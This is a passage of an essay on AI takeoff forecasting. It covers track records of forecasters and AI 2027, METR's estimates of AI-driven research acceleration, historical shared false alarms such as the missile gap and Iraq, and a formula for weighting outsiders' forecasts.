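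Yudkowsky's most relevant prediction comes from his 2008 debate with Hanson. He imagined a small team with a few deep insights and little computing power, working on "a brain in a box in a basement". Its AI would rewrite its own code and rapidly become far more capable than people. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, Yudkowsky suggested that economic output might plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. AI has since advanced through enormous amounts of computation and data, which is closer to what Hanson had emphasised. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky had been far too confident, but did not claim that a fast takeoff was impossible. A takeoff that begins in a giant data centre could still be fast.

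Garfinkel described his examples as cherry-picked. In later reflections on the post, he conceded that he had not properly defended his conclusion about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky. He narrowed his claim about takeoff to say that the arguments available in the 2000s had too many gaps to justify very high confidence in a fast one. He stood by his view that Yudkowsky tended towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He also mentioned the danger that at least one person who expects imminent doom might do something dramatic and very harmful because of it, which bears directly on the unilateralist's curse.

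In the main critical reply, an AI safety researcher argued that a mixed record comes with developing new ideas. The researcher added that most people with cleaner records had made no big claims, and that much of the community had since moved towards Yudkowsky's views. Garfinkel answered that having original ideas is different from having reliable probabilities. Both points seem right, and which one matters depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a research topic may do well to follow the person who first noticed a problem. But someone deciding whether to leak a safety memo needs a reliable probability, because in the earlier example 20% and 35% led to opposite choices.

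It is also not yet clear whose timelines were worse. In 2017 Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by January 2030. If we treat that date as his median and ignore the difference between extinction and the arrival of transformative AI, he will have been closer than Cotra's 2020 report only if transformative AI arrives before 2040.

### Forecasters from outside

If the community shared an error, people outside it might have avoided it. The best-known comparison is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament for experts and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records on general forecasting questions. According to a commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the superforecasters expected the most expensive AI training run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Cotra's report had predicted runs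 costing $1 billion by 2025. The commenter considered the superforecasters' figures massive underestimates.

Participants in the tournament also forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in 2025. The superforecasters had given this at least a 5% chance of happening by then. Christiano had given it 8% and Yudkowsky 16%. The result favours Yudkowsky over the superforecasters, but by at most 16 to 5, or about three to one. A single event that nobody thought likely is weak evidence about who forecasts best.

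Yudkowsky suspected that the superforecasters had picked up what Open Philanthropy wanted to hear. The commenter replied that in that case their forecasts would have been higher, since Open Philanthropy's staff expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. A simpler explanation is that most people underestimated AI in the early 2020s, but the AI safety community did so less. A later panel of experts assembled by the institute was also too cautious. It forecast a score of 14% for 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, but GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one group of them.

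Members of the community have sometimes overestimated progress too. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra scored the predictions for 2025 that she had made in December 2024. She had overestimated progress on every benchmark except a test of advanced mathematics. But she had expected leading AI companies' annualised revenue to reach $17 billion, and it reached $30.5 billion. This may be partly because the survey's figure for 2024 revenue, $4.5 billion, was too low. A friend of hers put it at $6.4 billion, and applying the growth she predicted to that figure would have given about $24 billion.

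Then in January 2026 she predicted that the longest METR time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. In February METR already estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which it corrected to about 12 hours in March. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) raised the year-end guess to more than 100 hours. A careful forecaster's predictions had therefore been too slow in 2020, too fast on benchmarks for 2025, and apparently too slow again for 2026, so moving them all in the same direction would not have corrected them.

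### How close was *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027* is a better test than most forecasts because it makes many dated, numerical predictions. Kokotajlo had written a similar year-by-year forecast in 2021, covering AI up to 2026. He told Asterisk, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had been looking at Cotra's work when he predicted revenue for 2023, so even forecasters who disagreed about dates drew on one another's work.

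In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of real events with the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. A pace of 100% would mean events were on schedule, and 50% that they were taking twice as long. They estimated the pace for 2025 at about 65%. In July 2026 they raised this estimate to about 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%.

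The increase comes from both faster progress and a change in method. The February score averaged across categories of prediction because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, and Lifland and Kokotajlo did not want these to dominate. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. The August grading dropped some older predictions. The forecasters also graded their own predictions, though they published each one with its result so that others could check.

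Some of the scenario's descriptions were wrong in ways that a percentage does not capture. The leading laboratory in the story is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put the real lead at no more than two months. The scenario also described China merging its AI projects, which had not happened by August 2026 as far as the forecasters knew. Their largest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they had chosen.

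Several newspapers reported that the AI 2027 forecasters had abandoned a confident prediction of AGI in 2027. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, replied that they had never been confident of that year, which was their most likely single date but earlier than their medians. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when the AI 2027 scenario came out. People who took its title as a forecast had therefore adopted an earlier date than the forecasters' medians.

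The pace also gives a rough way to update the scenario's dates. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and describes a takeoff that runs through 2027, from about 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of the pace, those figures become

21 / 0.65 = 32 months and 33 / 0.65 = 51 months

which puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

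This calculation lengthens the takeoff from 12 months to 18 only because it divides everything by 0.65. The grades for 2025 cover predictions about revenue, benchmarks and computing power in the period before takeoff. They contain almost no information about what happens once AI does most AI research. A forecaster could predict every event up to that point correctly and still be wrong by years about how long the next stage takes.

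### Has a takeoff begun?

In 2026 people began looking for direct evidence that AI was accelerating its own development. Chan and colleagues had argued that automating research could set off an intelligence explosion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claimed that a drastic acceleration was already under way. But the company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, found no sustained doubling of Anthropic's pace of progress due to AI.

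In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies on a logarithmic scale, AI alone had multiplied the pace by

2^0.8 = 1.7

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The same calculation at the ends of METR's range gives 1.2 and 2.4. A factor of 1.7 is a large effect but less than a doubling, so METR's central estimate does not contradict Anthropic's system card.

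Lifland and colleagues concluded that the AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, although the scenario's other measures had been running late. In August they had said that their timelines had barely changed. By 10 November they all thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They defined this as AI that a company would rather keep than the world's best human research team. Until then Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

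Christiano, the best-known defender of a slower takeoff, also changed his mind. He predicted very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that both changes were responses to METR's findings. He thought they went in the right direction but worried that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

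Agreement between rivals can be strong evidence, especially when one of them had spent years arguing the other side, but these forecasters revised their views at the same time and largely in response to the same report. If METR overestimated the acceleration, or attributed too much of it to AI, they will all have revised them too far. METR could study Anthropic more closely than most outsiders can, which makes its estimate more valuable but harder for others to check.

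In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own use of AI, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He compared the length of real research tasks that AI could complete with the lengths implied by *AI 2027* and by extrapolations of METR's series. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than either predicted. His explanation is that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier.

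Both findings could be correct. METR's estimate concerns Anthropic, which had not released comparable data for Naam to use. The two findings also measure different things. AI may double a research team's speed by writing code and running experiments, while people still choose the experiments and fix the ones that fail. Whether the speedup leads to a fast takeoff depends on how soon AI can do those remaining jobs.

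Estimates of how much AI speeds up individual workers vary even more. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a METR study that found programmers working 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thought this range was too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to risk working without it. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 reported an average speedup of four times. Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole. This matches METR's November figure only by coincidence, because METR was estimating progress rather than the speed of labour. Faster workers still have to wait for experiments to run, so a 1.7-fold increase in progress would normally require a larger increase in the speed of labour.

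Broad measures of capability showed no new acceleration up to the summer. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best models without extended reasoning gained only about 6.5 points in the 18 months from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024. Progress then became much faster, but estimates of its rate did not rise between January and August 2026. Cotra put the growth of the top score at 15.5 points a year in January, and the AI Futures Project used 15 in August. These figures would not show a takeoff that started in the autumn.

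### Telling a fast takeoff from a slow one

A single measurement of the pace of progress cannot settle the matter. Suppose a milestone is five years away at the historical pace, and AI currently multiplies that pace by 1.7. The next table shows three ways the multiplier could develop.

| AI's effect on the pace | After three months | After one year | Time to finish the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.9 years |
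| Doubles every two years | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.0 years |
| Doubles every six months | 2.4 | 6.8 | 1.2 years |

After three months, all three cases would still fall within the uncertainty of METR's estimate (about 1.2 to 2.4), but after a year they would be easy to distinguish. Repeated measurements by the same method would therefore be far more informative than one dramatic result. Researchers would also have to separate AI's contribution from that of extra staff and computing power, since a company that doubles its spending will speed up even if AI contributes nothing.

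Evidence about research taste would also help, because research taste has a large effect on takeoff speed in the AI Futures Project's model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. If later tests found the same ability on open-ended projects, one of the main reasons to expect a slow takeoff would be much weaker. A slower takeoff would look more likely if AI kept improving on checkable tasks but still needed human help with the real projects in Naam's data.

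Another data series that may be useful is the perplexity of OpenAI's base models over time. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI released it in December 2026 and proposed it as a way to track progress. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If it began to fall faster than growth in computing power could explain, that would suggest AI was improving the underlying algorithms at an increasing rate.

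The fastest forecasts will soon be tested. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research put the chance of this at about 6%, using a definition precise enough for others to check. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by then, very short timelines will lose some support. But that would be little evidence about takeoff speed, since AI could arrive later than Anthropic expected and still improve within months.

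The economic signs of a takeoff would probably come last. Even a slow takeoff, as Christiano defines it, involves world output doubling in four years, which requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with 2% to 3% now. A researcher with a worrying memo would have to decide long before growth figures like that appeared.

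## Have groups acted on a shared alarm before?

Groups of experts have several times acted on a shared alarm before anyone could confirm it. Three well-documented alarms proved false: the fear of a German atomic bomb, the American "missile gap" of the late 1950s, and the belief in 2002 that Iraq still had banned weapons. These cases are better evidence of shared error than of the unilateralist's curse, because presidents and committees made the main decisions. Many people had to approve each one, and nearly all of them relied on the same assumption.

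### The German atomic bomb

Scientists in Germany first split uranium in 1938. Physicists who had fled Europe, including Leo Szilárd and Enrico Fermi, knew how able their former colleagues were. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014), many believed Germany might be two years ahead. Without evidence to the contrary, they assumed its best scientists were building a bomb with the full support of German industry. Makhijani, who later interviewed one of them, Joseph Rotblat, considers this the overriding reason they joined the American project.

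Szilárd had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, urging him to support atomic research. Roosevelt approved a full programme in October 1941, and in its peak year the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American national output.

The physicists had inferred what Germany was doing from their own knowledge. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the project's Chicago laboratory but had no access to intelligence about the German work, warned that if the Germans knew as much as the Americans, they could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. German scientists understood the possibilities, but at about the same time they and their government decided that a bomb would take too long and use too many resources.

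British intelligence, which had a spy in Germany, concluded by the end of 1943 that Germany's atomic bomb project was not a serious threat. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, replied that he could not treat a lack of evidence as proof. He sent his own scientists to follow the Allied armies through Europe on the Alsos mission. Ordinary intelligence officers could not do this work because the project had to keep atomic energy secret from them, and they would not have known what to look for. In November 1944 the mission's chief scientist concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to having one.

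Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Los Alamos laboratory so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using a bomb. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled staying on despite his doubts in case the Germans found a shortcut. He resigned when he learned that they had abandoned their bomb project, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had joined for the same reason, but he was the only one to leave. *Rotblat Account* lists the explanations he heard for staying. Some wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan. A few agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

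Rotblat's departure could have prompted others to reconsider. But the head of security at Los Alamos insisted he tell nobody why he was leaving, and Rotblat agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. In the model of rational groupthink by Harel and colleagues, people see what others do but not the evidence behind it. Rotblat's colleagues were worse off, because they had a false explanation for his departure.

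The decision to start the project may still have been right. Suppose, for illustration, that facing a German bomb without an American one would have been ten times as bad as building a bomb needlessly. If p is the probability of a German bomb, the value of going ahead is

10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

which is positive when p is above 9%. A well-informed physicist could easily have put the chance higher than that in 1942. By the end of 1944 it was much harder to do so, and anyone whose only reason was Germany should then have reconsidered.

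### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American analysts had little idea how many more would follow. Daniel Ellsberg, who would later leak the Pentagon Papers, was then at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force. He told The Real News that he and his colleagues thought of the Soviet leaders as "Hitler with nuclear weapons". They took it for granted that the Soviets would build missiles as fast as possible, to destroy American bombers on the ground or blackmail the United States into submission.

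*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history, compares the official projections of February 1960 with the numbers analysts later established.

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number | Intelligence agencies' projection | Air Force projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Middle of 1961 | 4 | 140 to 200 | 185 |
| Middle of 1962 | 38 | 250 to 350 | 385 |
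| Middle of 1963 | 91 | 350 to 450 | 640 |

The agencies' projection for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. Parkinson and Potter attribute the error mainly to the agencies not knowing that the Soviet leadership had decided to deploy very few of its unwieldy first missile. The strongest evidence available was misleading, because the Soviets were still testing that missile.

Analysts did respond to some of the contrary evidence. An expert panel had expected the Soviets to run 20 to 30 more tests by July 1959, but when it met that August it found they had run only 15. It concluded that the Soviets were working at a deliberate pace rather than on a crash programme, though it still thought they might deploy 400 to 500 missiles.

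The analysts also shared a source who wanted to mislead them. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* quotes Khrushchev telling his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

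The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961) estimated that the Soviets already had 50 to 100 launchers. The Air Force thought they had at least 120, while the Army and Navy correctly thought they had no more than a few. Ellsberg recalled that his Air Force colleagues regarded the low estimates as close to treason, because they suspected the Army and Navy of trying to limit the Air Force's budget. The Air Force had a similar interest in high estimates, and so did John F. Kennedy, who campaigned for president on the missile gap.

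In September, after satellites had photographed much more of the country, the agencies cut their estimate to 10–25 launchers (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). The Air Force still thought there had been about 50 in mid-1961. It relied partly on the disputed assumption about Soviet aims, taking the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as evidence of a large force.

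Ellsberg, by then working at the Pentagon, learned that month that the true number was four. The colleague who told him had broken secrecy rules, so Ellsberg could not tell people at RAND, who went on planning for a threat that did not exist. He thought the discovery should have made the government rethink its whole view of Soviet intentions. Instead, a group of officials from several agencies asked whether the planned American forces were adequate, but not whether they were too large. According to Ellsberg, the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, could not justify more than about 400 missiles but settled on 1,000 for political reasons.

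Wohlstetter (1974) argued that after the missile gap, which lasted about three years, the United States underestimated Soviet deployments for far longer. People who had concluded that the agencies always exaggerated would therefore soon have been wrong too. Wohlstetter had been a leading strategist at RAND, so he had a reputation to defend, but a group can clearly overcorrect after a well-known mistake.

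### Iraq's missing weapons

Overcorrection also contributed to the intelligence failure over Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme had been much more advanced than American agencies had believed, and analysts did not want to underestimate it again. In October 2002 the agencies produced a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

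In July 2004 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that most of the main judgments in the intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons were either overstated or unsupported by the evidence. Analysts had assumed that Iraq had active weapons programmes and interpreted ambiguous evidence to fit that assumption. The committee also criticised "layering", in which analysts built one judgment on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. If a conclusion depends on three steps, each with an 80% chance of being right given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all three are right is only 51%, but an analyst who treats each step as settled will feel almost certain of the conclusion.

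The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons came mainly from an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed on what he said, which led to about a hundred American reports. In March 2005 a presidential commission led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman concluded that he had invented his account, and that American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. The number of reports made the evidence look stronger than it was, because nearly all of it came from one man.

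Parts of the US government dissented on the nuclear programme. Specialists at the Department of Energy doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were meant for enriching uranium, and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the evidence for a revived programme was inadequate. United Nations inspectors, who had returned to Iraq in November 2002, were also checking independently. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

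### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Belfield (2022) applies the stories of Szilárd and Ellsberg to AI in *Are you really in a race?* He fears that people who worry about AI will become convinced that a dangerous rival, probably China, is about to build artificial general intelligence first. They might then support a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project and later find that there had been no race. He advises them to find out what the rival is really doing and to be suspicious of demands for secrecy. He also reminds scientists that such programmes depend on their work, so they can quit or refuse to join.

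Belfield sees a strong resemblance between the AI safety community and RAND in the 1950s, where people worked long hours, argued bluntly and believed they understood a danger better than the public or the president did. Ellsberg and another young analyst did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. People facing a real emergency might behave in the same way, so the resemblance is weak evidence that an alarm is false.

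The historical alarms also concerned facts that already existed, such as how many missiles the Soviets had, and spies, satellites and inspectors could check them. A fast takeoff has not happened yet, so researchers cannot observe it directly, though they can look for early signs.

Belfield's cases are more useful for separating beliefs about technology from beliefs about rivals. The physicists were right that an atomic bomb was possible, and the missile analysts were right that the Soviet Union could build ICBMs. Both groups were wrong about what the rival had decided to do. Someone could likewise be right about a fast takeoff and wrong about a race. If someone gives a fast takeoff a 50% chance and thinks that, given one, there is a 30% chance a reckless rival would otherwise get there first, the chance of both is only 15%. In AI, several companies compete openly, so the harder questions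 are how close the rivals are and whether they would slow down if others did.

One reader of *Are you really in a race?* accused Belfield of judging in hindsight, since the physicists had good reason to fear a Nazi bomb given what they knew. Belfield agreed that they were arguably right to start. Another reader objected that both main cases support the same lesson, while Belfield mentions opposite cases only briefly, such as when American officials expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in 1949. Belfield replied that he had written a cautionary tale and was not claiming that mistaken races were more common than missed ones.

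### A shared alarm that was right

In January and February 2020, members of the rationalist and effective altruist communities, which overlap heavily with the AI safety community, warned that the new coronavirus could cause a pandemic. By the end of February, LessWrong users were collecting advice on how to prepare. On 29 February, the US surgeon general was still telling the public to stop buying masks, and the World Health Organization did not call the outbreak a pandemic until 11 March.

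The people who gave these early warnings read the same case counts from China, the same epidemiologists and one another's posts. They also shared a correct argument about exponential growth. If infections double every three days, they grow tenfold in ten days, so a small number of cases today is not reassuring.

That February, Jacob Falkovich's essay *Seeing the Smoke* described a 1968 experiment in which smoke began to fill a room. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Falkovich thought that many people were staying calm about the virus because everyone around them was calm, which would mean that their reassurance also came from a shared source.

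Some outsiders also acted early. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and several epidemiologists gave early public warnings. The community was ahead of many Western officials and journalists, but it was partly relaying what specialists had said. Some of its own advice, such as covering door handles with copper tape, was poor because infection from surfaces turned out to matter little.

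The warnings were also easy to check, because new case numbers arrived every day. Most of the steps people took, such as buying extra food or working from home, were minor and reversible. Being right about Covid-19 therefore shows that a close-knit group can recognise a real danger early, but it is weaker evidence that such a group should be trusted to take a drastic step.

The episode also shows the problem with learning only from false alarms. Someone who studied Iraq and the missile gap might discount any alarm that a close-knit group shares, and would then have ignored the warnings about the virus. Sensible precautions will also often prove unnecessary. In the earlier calculation about the German bomb, going ahead was worthwhile at any probability above 9%. If a group acted every time it correctly put the danger at 10%, nine out of ten of its alarms would be false, even though every decision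 was sound. Historical cases can therefore help explain how a mistaken alarm survives, but we cannot estimate how often shared alarms are mistaken from a handful of famous ones.

### One argument, several laboratories

Several leading AI companies began with a similar argument that powerful AI is coming whoever builds it and could be disastrous in the wrong hands, so a careful group should be among the builders. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. That December, they and several others announced OpenAI, writing that when human-level AI came within reach, a leading laboratory should be able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

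Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company argued that AI might soon have an enormous effect on the world and that some of the most important safety research required access to the most advanced models. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board, launched xAI in 2023. He said he would have preferred to pause advanced AI but did not think a pause was realistic. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, helped found Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to build superintelligence while keeping safety ahead of capabilities.

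Many of the founders had worked together and drew on the same debates about the dangers of AI, so their decisions were not independent. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had said that the company's launch had badly damaged humanity's chances of survival. He and the founders agreed that advanced AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether a careful group should build it. As in the model of clustered errors, several people took the same step because of one shared argument, so the four new laboratories do not independently confirm that the argument is sound.

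Even if the argument holds for the first careful laboratory, it may not hold for the fourth. Suppose that two careless laboratories already exist and that every laboratory is equally likely to end up in the lead. Suppose also that a careful leader is worth ten units more than a careless one, and that each new laboratory does one unit of harm by speeding up the race.

| Careful laboratories already present | Increase in the chance that a careful one leads | Net value of adding another |
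|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 percentage points | +2.3 |
| 1 | 17 points | +0.7 |
| 2 | 10 points | 0 |
| 3 | 7 points | −0.3 |

The result depends on how many of the existing laboratories the founder considers careful. In the last row, three of the five existing laboratories are careful. A founder who considers all five careless will expect a new laboratory to raise the chance of a careful leader from zero to one in six, for a net value of +0.7. Founders often distrusted the existing companies. Altman wanted an alternative to Google, and Musk had criticised OpenAI's direction before he launched xAI. If founders also tend to overrate their own caution, too many of them will conclude that another laboratory is needed.

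Defenders can reply that a careful laboratory may do good without leading, by publishing safety research or setting standards that its rivals adopt. Anthropic also said it had held back an early version of Claude in 2022 to avoid speeding up the race. Critics doubt that laboratories can keep up such restraint while competing. A commenter on Belfield's essay argued that laboratories should not excuse their own work by assuming that others are probably closer to the goal.

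Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without these companies. Google was already investing heavily in AI before OpenAI existed, so the founders may have been right that others would build it anyway. But their claim is harder to test than Rotblat's reason for going to Los Alamos, because each new laboratory makes theirs more likely to be true.

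## How much weight should outsiders' views get?

An outsider can improve a community's forecast without being a better forecaster than its members. Someone whose training, sources and social ties differ from theirs is less likely to make the same mistakes, so some of the errors cancel when we combine the two views. The right weight for the outsider's view depends on how accurate the outsider is, how accurate the community's average is, and how closely the errors of the two are related.

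### The best weight for one outsider

Let A be the variance of the error in the community's average and τ² the variance of the outsider's error. Let c be the covariance of the two errors, which is zero if they are unrelated and positive if they tend to fall on the same side of the truth. If the outsider gets weight w and the community's average gets the rest, the combined error has variance

w²τ² + (1 − w)²A + 2w(1 − w)c

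Setting the derivative with respect to w equal to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

w = (A − c) / (A + τ² − 2c)

Bates and Granger published this method for pairs of forecasts in 1969. Newbold and Granger extended it to more than two forecasts five years later, according to *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022).

Suppose twenty AI safety researchers make individual errors with variance 1 and correlation ρ = 0.6. The variance of their average is 0.6 + 0.4/20 = 0.62. Adding a twenty-first researcher from the same community lowers it to 0.619, and adding more insiders can't bring it below 0.60. Adding an outsider who is only as accurate as one insider, but whose errors are unrelated to the community's, lowers it to 0.38 if the outsider's view gets the optimal weight of 0.62/1.62, or 38%. Weighting all 21 people equally would give the outsider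 about 5% and leave the variance at 0.56.

The formula does not automatically give outsiders more weight. For a twenty-first insider, whose error has a covariance of 0.6 with the average of the other twenty, it gives a weight of exactly 1/21.

Suppose the community's average probability of a fast takeoff is 50% and the outsider's is 5%. Because probabilities are limited to between 0% and 100%, it is better to apply the weights to the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which have no limits. The combined probability is 24.5% if the outsider gets 38% of the weight, and 46.5% if the outsider gets one vote in 21. In the earlier example, leaking the memo was worthwhile if the probability was above 29%, so the first method favors keeping the memo private and the second favors leaking it.

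### Less accurate outsiders

Outsiders will often know less about AI than insiders. The table shows the best weight for outsiders of different accuracy, with the remaining error variance in brackets. Without any outsider, the error variance would be 0.62.

| Outsider's error variance | Unrelated errors (c = 0) | Partly shared (c = 0.3) | As related as an insider's (c = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% (0.38) | 31% (0.52) | 5% (0.62) |
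| 2 | 24% (0.47) | 16% (0.57) | 1% (0.62) |
| 4 | 13% (0.54) | 8% (0.59) | 1% (0.62) |

An outsider with four times an insider's variance typically makes errors twice as large. If those errors are unrelated to the community's, adding this outsider still helps more than adding any number of new insiders. This holds even if the outsider's errors are typically four times as large as an insider's, though the improvement is then tiny.

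The less accurate an outsider is, the less correlated their error can be with the community's before their view deserves no weight. The best weight reaches zero when c equals A. For an outsider as accurate as one insider, this happens when the correlation between their error and the error in the community's average reaches 0.79. For an outsider whose error has four times the variance, it happens at 0.39.

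An outsider's view is even more useful when its errors tend to go in the opposite direction from the insiders' errors. If c were −0.3 and the outsider were as accurate as one insider, the remaining variance would be only 0.24. But Wang and colleagues note that forecasts rarely fall on opposite sides of the truth, because forecasters use overlapping information and similar methods.

Groups of outsiders also share errors. Suppose twenty people from another field each have an error variance of 4, a correlation of 0.6 with one another, and no errors in common with the AI safety community. Including their average in the combined estimate lowers its variance to 0.50, while including only one of them lowers it to 0.54. Including two equally accurate people, one from each of two unrelated fields, would lower it to 0.47. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) cites a similar finding by Libby and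 Blashfield from 1978, that most of the improvement in accuracy comes from combining the first two or three forecasts.

### Can anyone measure the right weight?

Opinions alone are not enough to determine the best weight, because the spread of views inside the community leaves out the error its members share. The gap between the community's average and the outsider's view has variance A + τ² − 2c, which is the denominator of the formula for the weight, but the numerator also depends on how far each is from the truth. If A is 0.62, τ² is 1 and c is 0, the outsider deserves 38% of the weight. Swapping the values of A and τ² leaves the typical gap unchanged but raises the outsider's share to 62%.

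Questions with known answers can help estimate c. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that, in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI won gold in 2025, earlier than either group expected. One question is far too little to estimate c, but it is a reason not to treat superforecasters' errors as unrelated to those of AI experts. Researchers could also ask outsiders what they rely on, since an economist who extrapolates METR's time horizons, for example, will repeat any mistake in that series.

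Bates and Granger's procedure began by checking each set of forecasts for bias and correcting it. Nobody can do this for takeoff, because there are no past takeoffs to compare the forecasts with. Wang and colleagues report that even with plenty of past data, simple averages often do better than carefully estimated weights. The usual explanation is that the estimated weights contain errors too.

Simply averaging the community's view with the outsider's would be risky here, because it gives the outsider half the weight no matter how little they know. A smaller fixed weight is safer, as the next table of error variances shows.

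| Outsider | No weight | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As accurate as one insider, c = 0 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| As accurate as one insider, c = 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Four times the variance, c = 0 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 1.16 |
| Four times the variance, c = 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 1.31 |

Giving outsiders' views a weight of 20% helps in three of the four cases and does little harm in the other. But this figure depends on the community's errors being strongly correlated. If that correlation (ρ) were 0.1, an independent outsider as accurate as one insider should get a weight of only 13%.

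### Sceptics and concerned researchers compare views

If outsiders disagree only because they haven't absorbed the arguments, discussion should bring the two sides together. The journal article *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports a test of this from April and May 2023, with eleven people sceptical about catastrophic risk from AI and eleven concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, several of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

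Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended question sessions with experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for questions that would change their minds.

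The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because of the political response to AI risk, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

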